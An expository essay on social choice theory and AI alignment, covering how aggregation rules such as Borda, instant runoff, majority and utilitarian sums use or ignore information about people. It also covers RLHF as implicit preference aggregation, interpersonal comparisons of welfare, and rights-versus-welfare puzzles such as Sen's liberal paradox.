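# Which Information About People an AI System's Collective Decisions May Use

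## What an aggregation rule sees and what it ignores

Social choice theory is the study of procedures that turn information about individuals into one decision for the group. Its oldest subjects are elections and committees. The modern field, which the economist Kenneth Arrow founded around 1950, also covers ranking economic policies by how well they serve a population. AI systems now raise the same problem, because a chatbot, a recommendation feed or a self-driving car applies one policy to many people who disagree about what that policy should be. Some procedure determines the policy, whether or not anyone designed it to, and it uses some facts about those people and ignores others.

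The basic model has a set of individuals and a set of options, such as candidates, policies or possible replies from a chatbot. Each individual supplies an input, which is a vote for one of two options in the simplest case and a ranking of all the options in the standard case. The profile is the list of these inputs, with one entry per person. An aggregation rule is a function that assigns a collective decision to every profile.

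Three people voting yes or no can produce eight profiles. If each profile may lead to yes, no or a tie, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules, even for a group this small. One is majority rule. Another is dictatorship, in which the decision always copies the vote of one person, fixed in advance. Theorists impose conditions so that the choice of rule isn't arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that majority rule is the only rule for two options that meets four conditions. The rule must handle every possible profile. The result must stay the same if voters swap ballots (anonymity), and it must reverse if every voter reverses their vote (neutrality). Finally, a voter who moves towards an option must never hurt it, and must break a tie in its favour.

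Anonymity and neutrality in effect forbid an aggregation rule from using certain information. Under anonymity it can't use who cast which ballot, and under neutrality it can't use what the options are. There can be good reasons to lift either ban. For example, a jury that needs a two-thirds majority to convict violates neutrality because it treats guilt and innocence differently, as most people think it should.

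The economist Amartya Sen (2011) points out in *The Informational Basis of Social Choice* that every procedure of social choice uses some kinds of information and ignores the rest, and that much of the difference between procedures is in which kinds they use. Majority decision uses votes and takes no direct account of the voters' social standing, their wealth, or how strongly they feel. Suppose three commuters vote on a new bus timetable. Two of them would get to work five minutes earlier, but the third, who is poor and has no car, would lose the only bus that gets her there. The timetable passes by two votes to one, and it would still pass if she were rich or if her loss were trifling.

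The word "direct" matters in Sen's claim, because the third commuter's poverty may well be why she votes no and so can affect the result through her ballot. But her ballot counts exactly as much as a rich opponent's. The informational basis of a rule is the information that can change its result. To test whether a fact belongs to it, we can change that fact alone, hold the rest of the profile fixed, and see whether the result can ever change. This test is useful because people seldom state what their rules exclude, as Sen (1986) observes in *Information and invariance in normative choice*. For example, someone who proposes a majority vote excludes poverty from the decision without mentioning it.

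### One set of ballots, three winners

Rules can also use different information from identical ballots. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options.

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
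| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, gives an option two points for each voter who ranks it first, one point for each voter who ranks it second and none for a last place. C has six first places and thirteen second places, for a total of 25 points. B gets 24 and A gets 20, so C wins.

Instant runoff counts first-place votes, eliminates the option with the fewest, transfers those ballots to their next choice and counts again. C has six first-place votes, against eight for A and nine for B, so the rule eliminates C. Four of C's six voters rank A next, so A beats B by 12 votes to 11.

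Ranked pairs works from head-to-head contests. If A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, the majorities form a cycle. The rule drops the narrowest win in the cycle, A's one-vote win over B. That leaves B above C and C above A, so B wins.

So every option wins under one of the rules, though the ballots are the same. To see which information each rule uses, suppose the nine voters in the third row swap C and A but keep B on top. The Borda count now gives A 29 points, B 24 and C 16, and A beats both B and C head-to-head, so both rules switch to A. Instant runoff had already elected A, and its count stays the same because B remains until the last round, so the lower places on those nine ballots are never counted.

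The Borda count and ranked pairs can both be computed from the same three head-to-head tallies, so they share an informational basis even though their results differ. C's 25 Borda points are its 15 votes against A plus its 10 against B, and the other options' points can be calculated the same way. The results differ because the Borda count adds each option's tallies together, whereas ranked pairs keeps the contests separate and uses the winner and margin of each.

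All three use only each voter's ranking of the options. A voter who finds B and C almost equally good may hand in the same ballot as a voter who dreads C.

A designer may leave out strength of feeling on purpose, so that nobody gains by exaggerating. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people rating a chatbot's reply from 0 to 10. One thinks it deserves a 3 and the other two give it a 6, so the average is 5. If the first person reports 0 instead, the average falls to 4, which is closer to what she wanted. The median is 6 either way, because it does not depend on how far below the others her rating lies. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) also remove the incentive to exaggerate in one of their proposals for AI systems, by reducing each participant's preferences to a bare vote on each decision. However,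 someone with a great deal at stake then has no way to register it.

### Serving the operator and serving everyone affected

A program that did what its owner wanted and affected nobody else would need no aggregation rule. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) divides alignment, the task of getting an AI system to pursue the right goals, into two kinds according to whose goals the system pursues. Direct alignment means that the system pursues its operator's goals, whatever it does to other people. Social alignment means that it pursues the goals of society more broadly, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The two differ because of externalities, which are effects on people who have not agreed to them and are not compensated.

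Their example is a developer who builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network. The model does so, and political polarisation rises sharply. The developer learns of this and changes nothing. The system succeeds at direct alignment because it does what its operator wants. But it fails the people who live in the more polarised society, many of whom may never have used the app. They are still stakeholders, because a stakeholder is anyone affected by the system's decisions.

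Self-driving cars are a similar case. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) points out that a faster car suits its occupants, while a slower one saves energy, which suits nearly everyone else. He cites a study by Mersky and Samaras in which energy use per mile varied by 13 percent depending on how engineers had programmed the car. A car that learns its driving style from its occupants in effect takes only their preferences into account, although its energy use affects other people too.

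Korinek and Balwit do not expect society to have a ranking ready for every such choice. One of their reasons is Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule for combining rankings can meet a few mild-looking conditions unless it makes one person a dictator. They therefore use a weaker standard, under which a system counts as socially aligned if it never goes against the comparisons on which people generally agree. People may agree, for example, that A is better than both B and C without agreeing how B compares with C. This standard is a sensible minimum, but it gives no guidance where stakeholders disagree, even when the system must still act, as a car must drive at some speed.

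### How chatbots come to have an aggregation rule

For language models, developers mostly fill this gap with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Wojtowicz and colleagues still describe in 2026 as the standard approach. In the basic version that Conitzer and colleagues describe, a developer shows people two replies to the same prompt and asks which is better. The developer then fits a reward model, typically a neural network, to give any possible reply a numerical score, adjusting the model until its scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and correction, to train the chatbot towards replies that the reward model scores highly.

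The fitting step in this pipeline is an aggregation rule, though it isn't labeled as one, because it turns many people's judgments into a single scoring of replies. The method assumes that one true reward function lies behind everybody's answers and that departures from it are noise. It therefore treats a lasting disagreement between two groups of evaluators the same way as a slip of attention. Conitzer and colleagues call the result a "rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation" and note that some standard versions implicitly use the Borda count. Wojtowicz and colleagues say that RLHF largely sidesteps the social choice question, but it would be as fair to say that RLHF answers it implicitly.

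The people who give the judgments are also a small and particular group. Developers have recruited evaluators through Mechanical Turk, Upwork and similar marketplaces for paid online work, whereas the stakeholders of a widely used chatbot include its users and many other people. In constitutional AI, a language model makes the judgments instead, using a written list of principles. This removes much of the need for human evaluators, but somebody still has to decide who writes the list and how to settle disputes about its contents.

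### Three decisions that designers cannot hand over

Baum divides the choices in designing any such system into standing, measurement and aggregation. Standing concerns who or what has its views counted. Measurement concerns how the designer learns those views, whether from votes, purchases, surveys, observed behaviour or even brain imaging. Aggregation concerns how the designer combines the separate views into one. In RLHF, the designer determines standing by hiring evaluators, measures their views by having them compare pairs of outputs, and aggregates those views by fitting a single reward model.

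Each of these can change what the system does. On measurement, Baum cites a review of 41 studies that estimated how much less people value future gains and losses than present ones. The yearly discount rates ran from minus 6 percent, at which the future counts for more than the present, to infinity, at which it counts for nothing. Some of the spread came from differences in what the studies asked about, but much of it seems to have come from how they asked. Similarly, if an environmentalist drives fast, a car that learns her preferences from her driving will speed, while one that learns them from a questionnaire will save energy. Either method could be said to capture her real view.

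Baum argues that designers cannot "let the AI figure it out", even if a capable enough AI could find out what people want and how they would like their wishes combined. A process can reconsider who has standing, but only through the procedure it started with. For example, women in the United States first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Any inquiry into who should count has to begin by consulting some people and combining their answers, and the designer chooses which people to consult and how to combine what they say.

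This seems right as an argument against neutrality. Developers who adopt "society's view" to avoid imposing their own already impose many of their own judgments in deciding what it is. Baum also argues that this strengthens the case for building in a fixed ethical theory. That is less convincing, because by his own account a fixed theory also has to settle whether future generations or the AI itself should count. The argument also doesn't imply that all starting points are equally good, since a designer who has to choose can still have better or worse reasons for the choice.

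### Meaningful, morally relevant, permissibly obtained

Information can be unfit for a collective decision for three separate reasons. It may reveal nothing about what people want or how they fare. It may be true but should make no difference to the decision. Or it may be informative and relevant, but nobody had the right to collect it.

Conitzer and colleagues give an example of meaningless input, in which evaluators sort a chatbot's replies into alphabetical order. The task is easy, and any of the rules above would accept the ranking, but the winner would reflect only spelling. Other cases are less clear, such as comparing one person's welfare with another's. Arrow held that this "has no meaning", while *The Possibility of Social Choice* (Sen, 1999) defends rough comparisons as intelligible and useful.

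Korinek and Balwit give an example of a system that uses morally irrelevant information. A developer builds software to screen job applications and leaves race out of the training data to avoid racial bias. The software instead picks up correlates of race, such as names, addresses and schools, and reproduces the bias in past hiring. This information is meaningful, since it predicts past decisions rather well, but it should not count. The example also shows that deleting a column from the data does not remove a fact from the informational basis if other columns carry it.

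Suppose a city's traffic system listened through people's phones, without permission, to learn where they would rather live, work and travel. This would be wrong even if the data were accurate and led to a better bus network, and even though a transport plan should reflect residents' wishes. Korinek and Balwit class surveillance as an externality, a harm to weigh against the benefits, and add that many forms of mass surveillance may be too harmful for any benefit to justify. Someone who regards privacy as a right would object to weighing it against benefits at all.

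## Rankings, strength of preference and comparisons between people

Arrow rejected comparisons of welfare between people, so his framework gives the aggregation rule only each person's ranking of the options. The group's ranking must cover every pair of options and be transitive, meaning that if x is above y and y is above z, then x is above z.

### Arrow's theorem

Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, sets out the four conditions that Arrow placed on such a rule:

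- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a group ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Pareto: if everyone prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of x against y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.

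Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule for a finite group can meet all four conditions. Majority rule, for example, meets the last three but fails the first, because ballots like the 23 above produce a cycle instead of a ranking.

Independence is the least obvious of the conditions, and it is the one that restricts information. Under independence, what people think of A can't affect the choice between B and C. The Borda count violates this condition. On the 23 ballots it put C just ahead of B, but B overtook C when nine voters moved A from last place to second, even though all 23 voters ranked B against C as before.

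One reason to want independence is that it protects the result from tampering. Without it, someone can change the ranking of two options by adding, removing or altering a third, as Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Welfarist Control Design*, an introduction to social choice for engineers who automate the sharing of scarce resources.

A drawback of independence is that it ignores third options, which can be evidence of how strongly people feel. If one voter puts five options between B and C and another puts none, the first probably cares more about which of the two wins. Roberts shows that the Borda count amounts to a guess of this kind. Someone who wants to maximise total welfare but has only rankings doesn't know which steps in a ranking are larger, so their best estimate is that all the steps are equal. Under that estimate, choosing the option with the most Borda points maximises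 expected total welfare. Arrow's framework therefore excludes strength of preference in two ways, because rankings don't record it and independence rules out inferring it.

### Why strength of preference is not enough

An obvious remedy is to ask people for more than a ranking. In 1970 Sen proposed a more general kind of aggregation rule, the social welfare functional. Its profile is a list of utility functions, one per person. Each function gives every option a number, with higher numbers for options that are better for that person. The output is still a ranking for the group.

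Some of the detail in these numbers is meaningless. A utility of 6 tells us nothing by itself, just as a weight of 6 tells us nothing without a unit. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, use invariance conditions to prevent a rule from relying on such detail. Each condition specifies a set of changes to the numbers and requires the rule to give the same group ranking after any of them. The more changes a condition covers, the less information the rule can use.

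If utilities are ordinal, only their order matters, so one may apply any increasing function to a person's numbers. If they are cardinal, one may only multiply the numbers by a positive constant and add a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. These changes preserve comparisons between a person's own gains, so it still makes sense to say that a move from x to y matters twice as much to her as a move from y to z.

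Sen showed that cardinal utilities do not remove Arrow's impossibility if each person's scale is separate from everyone else's. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) give a short proof in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. Because of independence, a rule that compares x with y can use only two numbers for each person. Multiplying both numbers by a positive constant and adding another constant can turn them into any other two numbers in the same order. If someone rates x at 1 and y at 9, for example, multiplying by 0.0125 and adding 0.9875 gives 1 and 1.1. A rule that has to ignore all such changes can therefore use only the order of the numbers, not the gap between them. Comparing the sizes of one person's gains would require at least three options, and independence limits the rule to two.

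So the rule faces Arrow's problem again. Blackorby and Bossert add the requirement that small changes in utility never cause large jumps in the ranking. The only rules that then satisfy the Pareto condition follow one person's utility and ignore everyone else's.

### Ana, Ben and Cleo

An example shows what comparisons between people add. Ana, Ben and Cleo must choose between x and y, and their utilities are as follows.

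| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 6 | 6 | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| y | 5 | 5 | 9 | 19 | 5 |

Majority rule picks x by two votes to one. The sum of utilities picks y, because Cleo's utility is 8 higher under y than under x, while Ana's and Ben's are each only 1 lower. The worst-off rule, or maximin, ranks options by their lowest utility. It also picks y, since the lowest utility is 5 under y and 1 under x.

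Dividing Cleo's numbers by 10 gives her 0.1 for x and 0.9 for y. Her preferences are unchanged, but x now has the larger total, 12.1 to 10.9. The result therefore depends on the size of Cleo's unit relative to Ana's and Ben's. If there is no fact about how those units compare, there is no fact about which option has the larger total.

Suppose we instead add 10 to Cleo's original numbers, making them 11 and 19. Both totals rise by 10, so the sum still picks y, by 29 to 23. But the worst-off rule switches to x. Cleo is now the best off under either option, so Ana and Ben have the lowest utility, which is 6 under x and 5 under y. Unlike the sum, the worst-off rule depends on levels, in this case on whether Cleo is worse off than the other two.

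Unlike the worst-off rule, the sum requires information about the size of each person's gains and losses. If we replace 1, 5, 6 and 9 in the original table with 1, 2, 8 and 9, everyone who was better off than someone else still is, so the worst-off rule still picks y. But Ana and Ben now lose 6 each by moving to y and Cleo still gains only 8, so x has the larger sum, 17 to 13.

Each of the five main invariance conditions permits only some of these changes. In the table below, u is a person's utility, a is a positive number and b is any number. The last column lists the main rules that satisfy each condition together with independence, unrestricted domain and the Pareto condition.

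| Invariance condition | Changes that may not affect the result | Comparisons the rule can use | Rules that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, non-comparable | Any increasing function, which may differ between people | Each person's own ranking | Only dictatorship |
| Cardinal, non-comparable | u becomes au + b, with a and b different for each person | In principle also a person's own gains, but independence makes them useless | Only dictatorship |
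| Cardinal, comparable units | u becomes au + b, with the same a for everyone but a different b for each person | One person's gain against another's loss | The sum, with or without weights |
| Ordinal, comparable levels | Any increasing function, the same for everyone | Who is better off than whom | The worst-off rule, leximin, and rules that follow another fixed position, such as the median |
| Full comparability | u becomes au + b, with the same a and b for everyone | Both gains and levels | The sum, the worst-off rule, leximin and some mixtures |

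Leximin refines the worst-off rule. If the worst-off people under two options are equally well off, it compares the next worst off, and so on until there is a difference.

Dictatorship satisfies all five conditions, but anonymity rules it out. In the third row, anonymity also rules out unequal weights, which leaves the plain sum.

D'Aspremont and Gevers found that, among the conditions they considered, the sum and leximin differ only in which comparisons the rule may use. This could suggest that the old dispute between utilitarians, who want the greatest total welfare, and those who put the worst off first is really about measurement. But they thought that once we allow any comparisons between people, the natural assumption is full comparability, which permits both rules.

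Blackorby and Bossert report a later theorem for groups of three or more. It adds a few mild requirements, one of which is that people whom a choice doesn't affect shouldn't influence it. The only rules left are leximin and those that follow the sum of welfare whenever the totals differ. Choosing between them takes a moral argument. Leximin favors the worst-off person even when she would gain very little and everyone else would lose a great deal, while the sum doesn't depend on how welfare is distributed.

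Even full comparability leaves out information that might matter. Adding the same constant to everyone's utility in every option doesn't change the ranking, so, as Roberts points out, a rule can't distinguish a society in abject poverty from one with unlimited riches. Nor can it become more averse to inequality as inequality grows. If it treats utilities of 10 and 10 as equally good as 8 and 14, it must also treat them as equally good as 9 and 12, or 6 and 18. To avoid this, we would need a fixed point on the scale, such as the level at which a life is barely worth living.

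Comparable units also require more than knowing whose gain or loss is larger. Suppose we know only that Cleo gains more from y than either Ana or Ben loses. If Ana and Ben each lose 1, the sum favours y when Cleo gains 8 but x when she gains 1.5. Roberts proves that a rule with only this kind of information about a pair of options can do no better than add up the utilities of two people and ignore everyone else.

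The solution is to use other options to compare the sizes of gains and losses. Suppose Cleo's gain from x to some option z equals Ana's loss from x to y, and Cleo's gain from z to y is greater than Ben's loss from x to y. Then y has a larger total than x. The sum therefore satisfies independence only after other options have helped to determine the numbers. Roberts remarks that this is not widely understood.

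### Can we compare one person's welfare with another's?

Every rule in the table except dictatorship relies on some comparison between people. The economist Lionel Robbins called such comparisons meaningless in the 1930s, and his view is still influential, but some comparisons are more doubtful than others. Most people understand the claim that one person is better off than another, but it is much harder to say what it would mean for one person to be three times as well off as another.

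Rough comparisons may also be enough. In Sen's example of the burning of Rome, we can be confident that the emperor Nero gained less than all the other Romans together lost, though nobody could put a figure on either. Sen proposes considering every way of scaling people's utilities against each other that seems reasonable, and ranking one option above another only if its total is at least as high on all of them. In the original example, y keeps the larger total unless we divide Cleo's numbers by 4 or more. So we only need to be sure that one of Cleo's units is worth more than a quarter of one of the others', without knowing the exact exchange rate.

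The philosopher Daniel Hausman raised a more specific objection in 1995. He argued that if a person's welfare is just the satisfaction of her preferences, the only defensible way to compare two people is by where an option lies between the bottom and top of each person's own scale. He thought this gives the wrong answers about who is well off, and concluded that welfare must be something other than preference satisfaction. This is a strong objection to deriving comparisons from preferences alone, but it has much less force if the numbers measure something else. D'Aspremont and Gevers point out in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (2002) that the same formal apparatus works for life expectancy or for the range of opportunities a person has.

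The economist John Harsanyi tried to defend preference-based comparisons between people using what he called extended preferences. These are preferences between whole positions, such as being Ana under x, with Ana's tastes, and being Cleo under y, with Cleo's tastes. He expected people who knew enough about human psychology to have the same extended preferences. This seems optimistic, since a monk and a banker could know everything about each other's lives and still disagree about which life is better.

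The legal scholar Matthew Adler's version allows for such disagreement. It pools the extended preferences of many well-informed judges and treats one life as better than another only where they all agree. This leaves many comparisons open, but as with Sen's proposal, the comparisons the judges agree on may settle the clearer cases.

D'Aspremont and Gevers accept in the 2002 survey that somebody has to choose a set of comparable numbers before applying any of these rules. If the numbers represent the value of income, the answer will depend heavily on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer, and perfectly rational observers can disagree about that. They can use the theory to work out what follows from each choice, but not to decide which choice to make.

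Nebel (2023) questions the invariance conditions themselves in *Ethics without numbers*. When we divided Cleo's numbers by 10, we may have only switched to a larger unit for the same welfare, in which case the sum's flip to x is an error. Or the stakes for her may really be a tenth of what we thought, in which case the flip is correct, because Ana and Ben now lose more from y than she gains. The numbers are the same in both cases, so an invariance condition requires the same result in both.

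Nebel concludes that the conditions do not follow from claims about what we can measure and compare. Someone could consistently think that we can compare people's levels of welfare and still accept a condition that stops the rule from using them, because they consider those levels morally irrelevant. Nebel grants that, other things being equal, a theory that satisfies the conditions is better than one that doesn't. But if he is right, a rule that violates one may still be meaningful, because it may reflect a real difference. To find out whether it does, we have to ask what the numbers represent.

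### Putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1

A common way to avoid the problem is to rescale each person's utilities so that her worst option gets 0 and her best gets 1, and then add them up. This can look like neutral data preparation that requires no comparisons between people, because dividing Cleo's numbers by 10 or adding 10 to them no longer changes the result.

When x and y are the only options, however, Ana and Ben each give 1 to x and 0 to y, and Cleo does the reverse. The totals, 2 for x and 1 for y, are the same as the counts in a majority vote. Rescaling has removed the information that Cleo had eight times as much at stake as either of the others.

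Then suppose someone proposes a third option, z, which Ana and Ben value at 0 and Cleo values at 5. Ana's and Ben's scales now run from 0 to 6, so y's score rises from 0 to 5/6 for each of them. Cleo still gives 0 to x and 1 to y. The total for y is now about 2.67, against 2 for x, so y wins. Option z finishes last with 0.5, but proposing it reversed the order of the other two. Hall and colleagues give a similar example, in which two options tie until the cost of a third changes.

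Rescaling therefore violates independence. It also still compares people, because it assumes that the difference between the worst and best options matters equally to everyone. If three colleagues are choosing a restaurant, two might have a slight preference between cuisines while the third has an allergy that one of the kitchens can't handle. Rescaling each person's preferences to run from 0 to 1 treats all three as having the same amount at stake.

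This step can be defended as fair because it limits how much influence any one person can have, and nobody can gain influence by multiplying all her numbers. But that is a moral argument for giving people an equal say, and a designer who relies on it should make it openly instead of describing the step as a technical correction.

### What two recent proposals assume

Developers who want a system to serve many people face the same choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose choosing the behaviour that maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities without letting anyone's welfare fall below a floor. They measure each person's welfare relative to a system that picks between two options at random, so a negative number means the person would do better with a coin toss.

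They tested this on human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies. In the chatbot data, from 2,387 people, both the plain sum and RLHF left some people worse off than a coin toss would. With a floor, nobody fell below it, but average welfare was lower, and the loss grew as the floor rose. Mathematically, the floor works by giving extra weight in the sum to the people who would otherwise fall below it.

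Adding people's utilities together requires comparable units. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimate each person's utilities from her own choices, using a standard model in which people choose more consistently when the options differ more in utility. The model assigns someone who picks one option over another 95 percent of the time a utility gap about three times as large as that of someone who picks it 73 percent of the time. Adding these utilities with equal weights assumes that people who choose more consistently have more at stake. That may often be false, since a tired or careless evaluator can choose inconsistently and still have a great deal at stake.

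Adjusting the weights could correct for this. For example, giving Cleo ten times the weight would undo dividing her numbers by 10. But someone would have to choose the weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite a theorem of Harsanyi's to justify using a weighted sum, and that theorem doesn't determine the weights.

Most of the floors they suggest are easier to defend because each compares a person only with herself, so multiplying her numbers by 10 doesn't change the guarantee. One guarantees that nobody does worse than under random choice. Another guarantees everyone at least what she would expect from a system that decides each question as a randomly chosen person would. A third limits each person's loss to some fraction of the most she could gain.

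The remaining floor is the highest level that the system can secure for everyone at once, and this does require comparisons between people. It also defines the worst-off person in an unusual way. Because everybody's scale starts at random choice, she is the one who gains least from the system, even if she is far richer and healthier than the rest.

Hall and colleagues leave the level of comparability to the engineer, who should decide which comparisons between people are justified, use the rule that follows from them, and state the assumption in the design specification. Their main example is a power grid that can't accept all the electricity its customers' solar panels produce, so the operator has to turn some away. If losing a unit of power harms every owner equally, the operator should minimise the total loss. If the operator can tell only which owners are harmed more, it should minimise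 the largest loss.

If the operator can't compare one owner's losses with another's at all, Hall and colleagues recommend a rule based on John Nash's theory of bargaining. The rule measures how much better each person does than under a fixed benchmark, here the loss of all her power, and multiplies these improvements. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, with a benchmark of 0, the product is 36 for x and 225 for y. Dividing Cleo's numbers by 10 changes the products to 3.6 and 22.5, so y still wins. The rule avoids the impossibility result by relaxing independence enough that the benchmark can affect the ranking.

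Stating the assumption is good practice because it gives the people affected something specific to dispute. But the argument for the product rule is weaker. Hall and colleagues apply it when the operator doesn't know the owners' costs or can't verify them, which is different from there being no fact about how those costs compare. Roberts draws this distinction and notes that we can try to estimate the missing information when a comparison is meaningful. If one owner lives on the income from her panels and another barely notices it, the operator may have good evidence that the same cut hurts the first owner much more, but the product rule would not use that evidence.

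## Personal attributes, rights and other facts besides preferences

A fact about a person can matter to a decision because it is evidence of her welfare, such as the fact that she lives on the income from her solar panels. But many people think some facts should count regardless of what they imply about welfare. They may think that someone who works hard deserves more than someone who doesn't, or that a benefit counts for less if it came from violating another person's rights.

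Anonymity and neutrality, two of the conditions in May's theorem, rule out the use of personal attributes, rights and other facts besides preferences. Anonymity requires that the result stay the same when people swap inputs. With more than two options, neutrality requires that if two options swap places in everyone's input, they also swap places in the result.

How much anonymity excludes depends on what people are imagined to swap. *In Defense of Welfarism* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2002) considers a rule that adds up utilities but counts one person's twice because she is hardworking. The usual version of anonymity swaps her utilities with someone else's but not her hard work, so the rule violates it. In the paper's version, people swap attributes along with utilities, so the double weight goes to whoever receives the hard work, and the rule satisfies anonymity. This version forbids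 only favouring someone for being that particular person. That prohibition is hard to object to, but it is so permissive that it also allows a rule giving every man two votes and every woman one.

### The welfarism theorem

Welfarism is the view that we should judge options only by the welfare each person has under them. It follows from three conditions that look much milder: unrestricted domain, independence and Pareto indifference. Pareto indifference requires the group to rank two options as equally good if everyone is equally well off under both.

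In the version that Blackorby and colleagues prove, the three conditions together exclude everything except utilities, although no single condition requires the rule to ignore rights or attributes. Independence, for example, lets the ranking of x against y depend on any fact about x and y, not just on people's utilities.

Suppose the rule ranks x, which respects people's privacy, above y, which violates it. The proof shows that the rule would still rank x above y if x violated privacy and y respected it, as long as everyone's utilities stayed the same.

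1. Consider two more options. Everyone is as well off under z as under x, but z violates privacy. Everyone is as well off under w as under y, but w respects privacy.
2. By Pareto indifference, x ties with z, and y ties with w. Since x is above y, z must be above w.
3. Now reverse the privacy facts about x and y, and change nothing about z and w. By independence, z is still above w.
4. By Pareto indifference, x still ties with z, and y still ties with w. So x is still above y.

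Unrestricted domain requires the rule to handle all these cases. The proof is longer with only three options, but the result is the same. A similar argument shows that the names of the options don't matter either.

Fleurbaey (2003), in *On the informational basis of social choice*, explains the result by what information each condition excludes. Pareto indifference excludes every feature of the options except their effect on utility, but it lets the rule use any fact about the people. His version of independence lets the rule use the features of the two options being compared, but it excludes every fact about the people except their utilities under those options. Under both conditions, the rule can use only the utilities and the set of available options.

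Blackorby and colleagues defend Pareto indifference with the principle that one option can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. Without it, they argue, a rule may recommend "empty gestures" that benefit no one. They add that the principle is only as good as the account of welfare it relies on, which should cover things like health, liberty, autonomy and personal relationships. This makes welfarism easier to accept, but it also means the theorem excludes less than it seems to. If losing her liberty lowers a person's welfare, a welfarist rule takes her liberty into account, though only through its effect on the number that represents her welfare.

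### Sen's torture example

In 1979 Sen challenged welfarism with an example in which two very different options have the same utilities. Person 1 is poor and hungry, and person 2 is rich.

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x: nothing changes | 40 | 100 |
| y: the government transfers food from person 2 to person 1 | 70 | 80 |
| z: the government lets person 1, a sadist, torture person 2 | 70 | 80 |

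The sum and the worst-off rule both rank y, the transfer, above x. Under Pareto indifference, z, the torture, must rank equal to y, so neither rule can rank the transfer above x without also ranking the torture above x. Sen concluded that we should give up Pareto indifference, and welfarism with it.

Blackorby and colleagues reply that the numbers are implausible. Torture victims suffer terribly, often for many years, so it is hard to believe that losing some food would be as bad. They add that a government couldn't license one act of torture without a more general law, which would do much more harm. Ng (1981), in *Welfarism*, similarly treats the ban on torture as a derived principle, which we keep because consistently following it serves welfare in the long run.

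This explains why it makes sense in practice for a welfarist to oppose torture, but it doesn't fully answer Sen. Unrestricted domain requires a rule to handle every combination of utilities and other facts, including this one, so a welfarist who relies on the theorem can't dismiss the example as unrealistic. Fleurbaey shows that a narrower range of cases can be enough for the theorem, but that range must still include many options that leave everyone equally well off while differing in other ways.

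A better reply, from Blackorby and colleagues, is to suppose that the utilities under z were 71 and 81. Anyone who still prefers y would then prefer an option that is worse for both people, including the victim. Sen's supporters can accept this, but they have to explain whom the ban on torture benefits in such a case.

### The liberal paradox

Sen argued in 1970 that individual rights can conflict with an even weaker principle, the Pareto condition in Arrow's theorem, which applies only when everyone strictly prefers one option to another. Blackorby and colleagues illustrate the problem with two friends, here called Paul and Rita, and a violent film. There are three options: only Paul sees the film, only Rita sees it, or nobody does.

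Paul would most like nobody to see it, but he would rather sit through it himself than let Rita go, because he worries about its effect on her character. Rita wants to see it, but she would prefer Paul to go instead, because she thinks it would help him face the realities of life.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul | Nobody | Only Paul | Only Rita |
| Rita | Only Paul | Only Rita | Nobody |

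Seeing a film is a private matter, so suppose Rita and Paul each have the right to decide between going alone and nobody going. Rita prefers going, so "only Rita" ranks above "nobody". Paul prefers not going, so "nobody" ranks above "only Paul". By transitivity, "only Rita" ranks above "only Paul". But both of them prefer "only Paul" to "only Rita", so the Pareto condition requires the opposite ranking.

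The conflict depends on meddlesome preferences and disappears if each of them cares only about their own evening. It can arise without any information about how strongly they feel.

Sen concluded that the Pareto principle is unacceptable as a universal rule. As Chang (2000) explains in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell drew the opposite lesson from similar conflicts. They argue that anyone who gives weight to fairness apart from people's utilities must sometimes favour a rule that makes everybody worse off, and that we should therefore base social choices on utilities alone.

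Blackorby and colleagues suggest making rights conditional. We usually justify a right over private matters partly because the choice affects the right's holder much more than anyone else. When that isn't true, they think the right may lapse. This removes the paradox, but a right that lapses when other people mind enough gives little protection to anyone whose private choices are unpopular.

Chang proposes making rights alienable, so their holders can give them up. He points out that a theory of fairness can contain several principles and give the Pareto principle priority over the rest. Fairness then matters only where people's preferences conflict. This seems right if Paul and Rita actually agree that he will go and she won't. It is less convincing if a system infers the agreement from their rankings. Rita may prefer Paul to go in her place and still object to anyone using that preference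 to decide whether she can see a film.

Another approach is to keep rights out of the group's ranking. In their 2002 survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers suggest that games are a better tool for discussing rights. In a game, Rita's right is her control over whether she goes. If she goes and Paul stays at home, both have exercised their rights, although both would have preferred the reverse. The outcome still violates the Pareto principle, but nobody has to claim that it is best for the group, only that each was entitled to make their own choice. A chatbot that lets each user set her own content filter takes this approach, because it leaves the decision to her instead of aggregating everyone's views about what she should read.

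### Weighing welfare against other facts

Roberts shows that even if we drop the Pareto principle, as Sen does, a rule usually needs much richer information about utility to weigh rights against welfare. If the rule has only rankings, and must never rank an option lower because everyone has come to like it more, then Arrow's other conditions require it to ignore people's preferences altogether.

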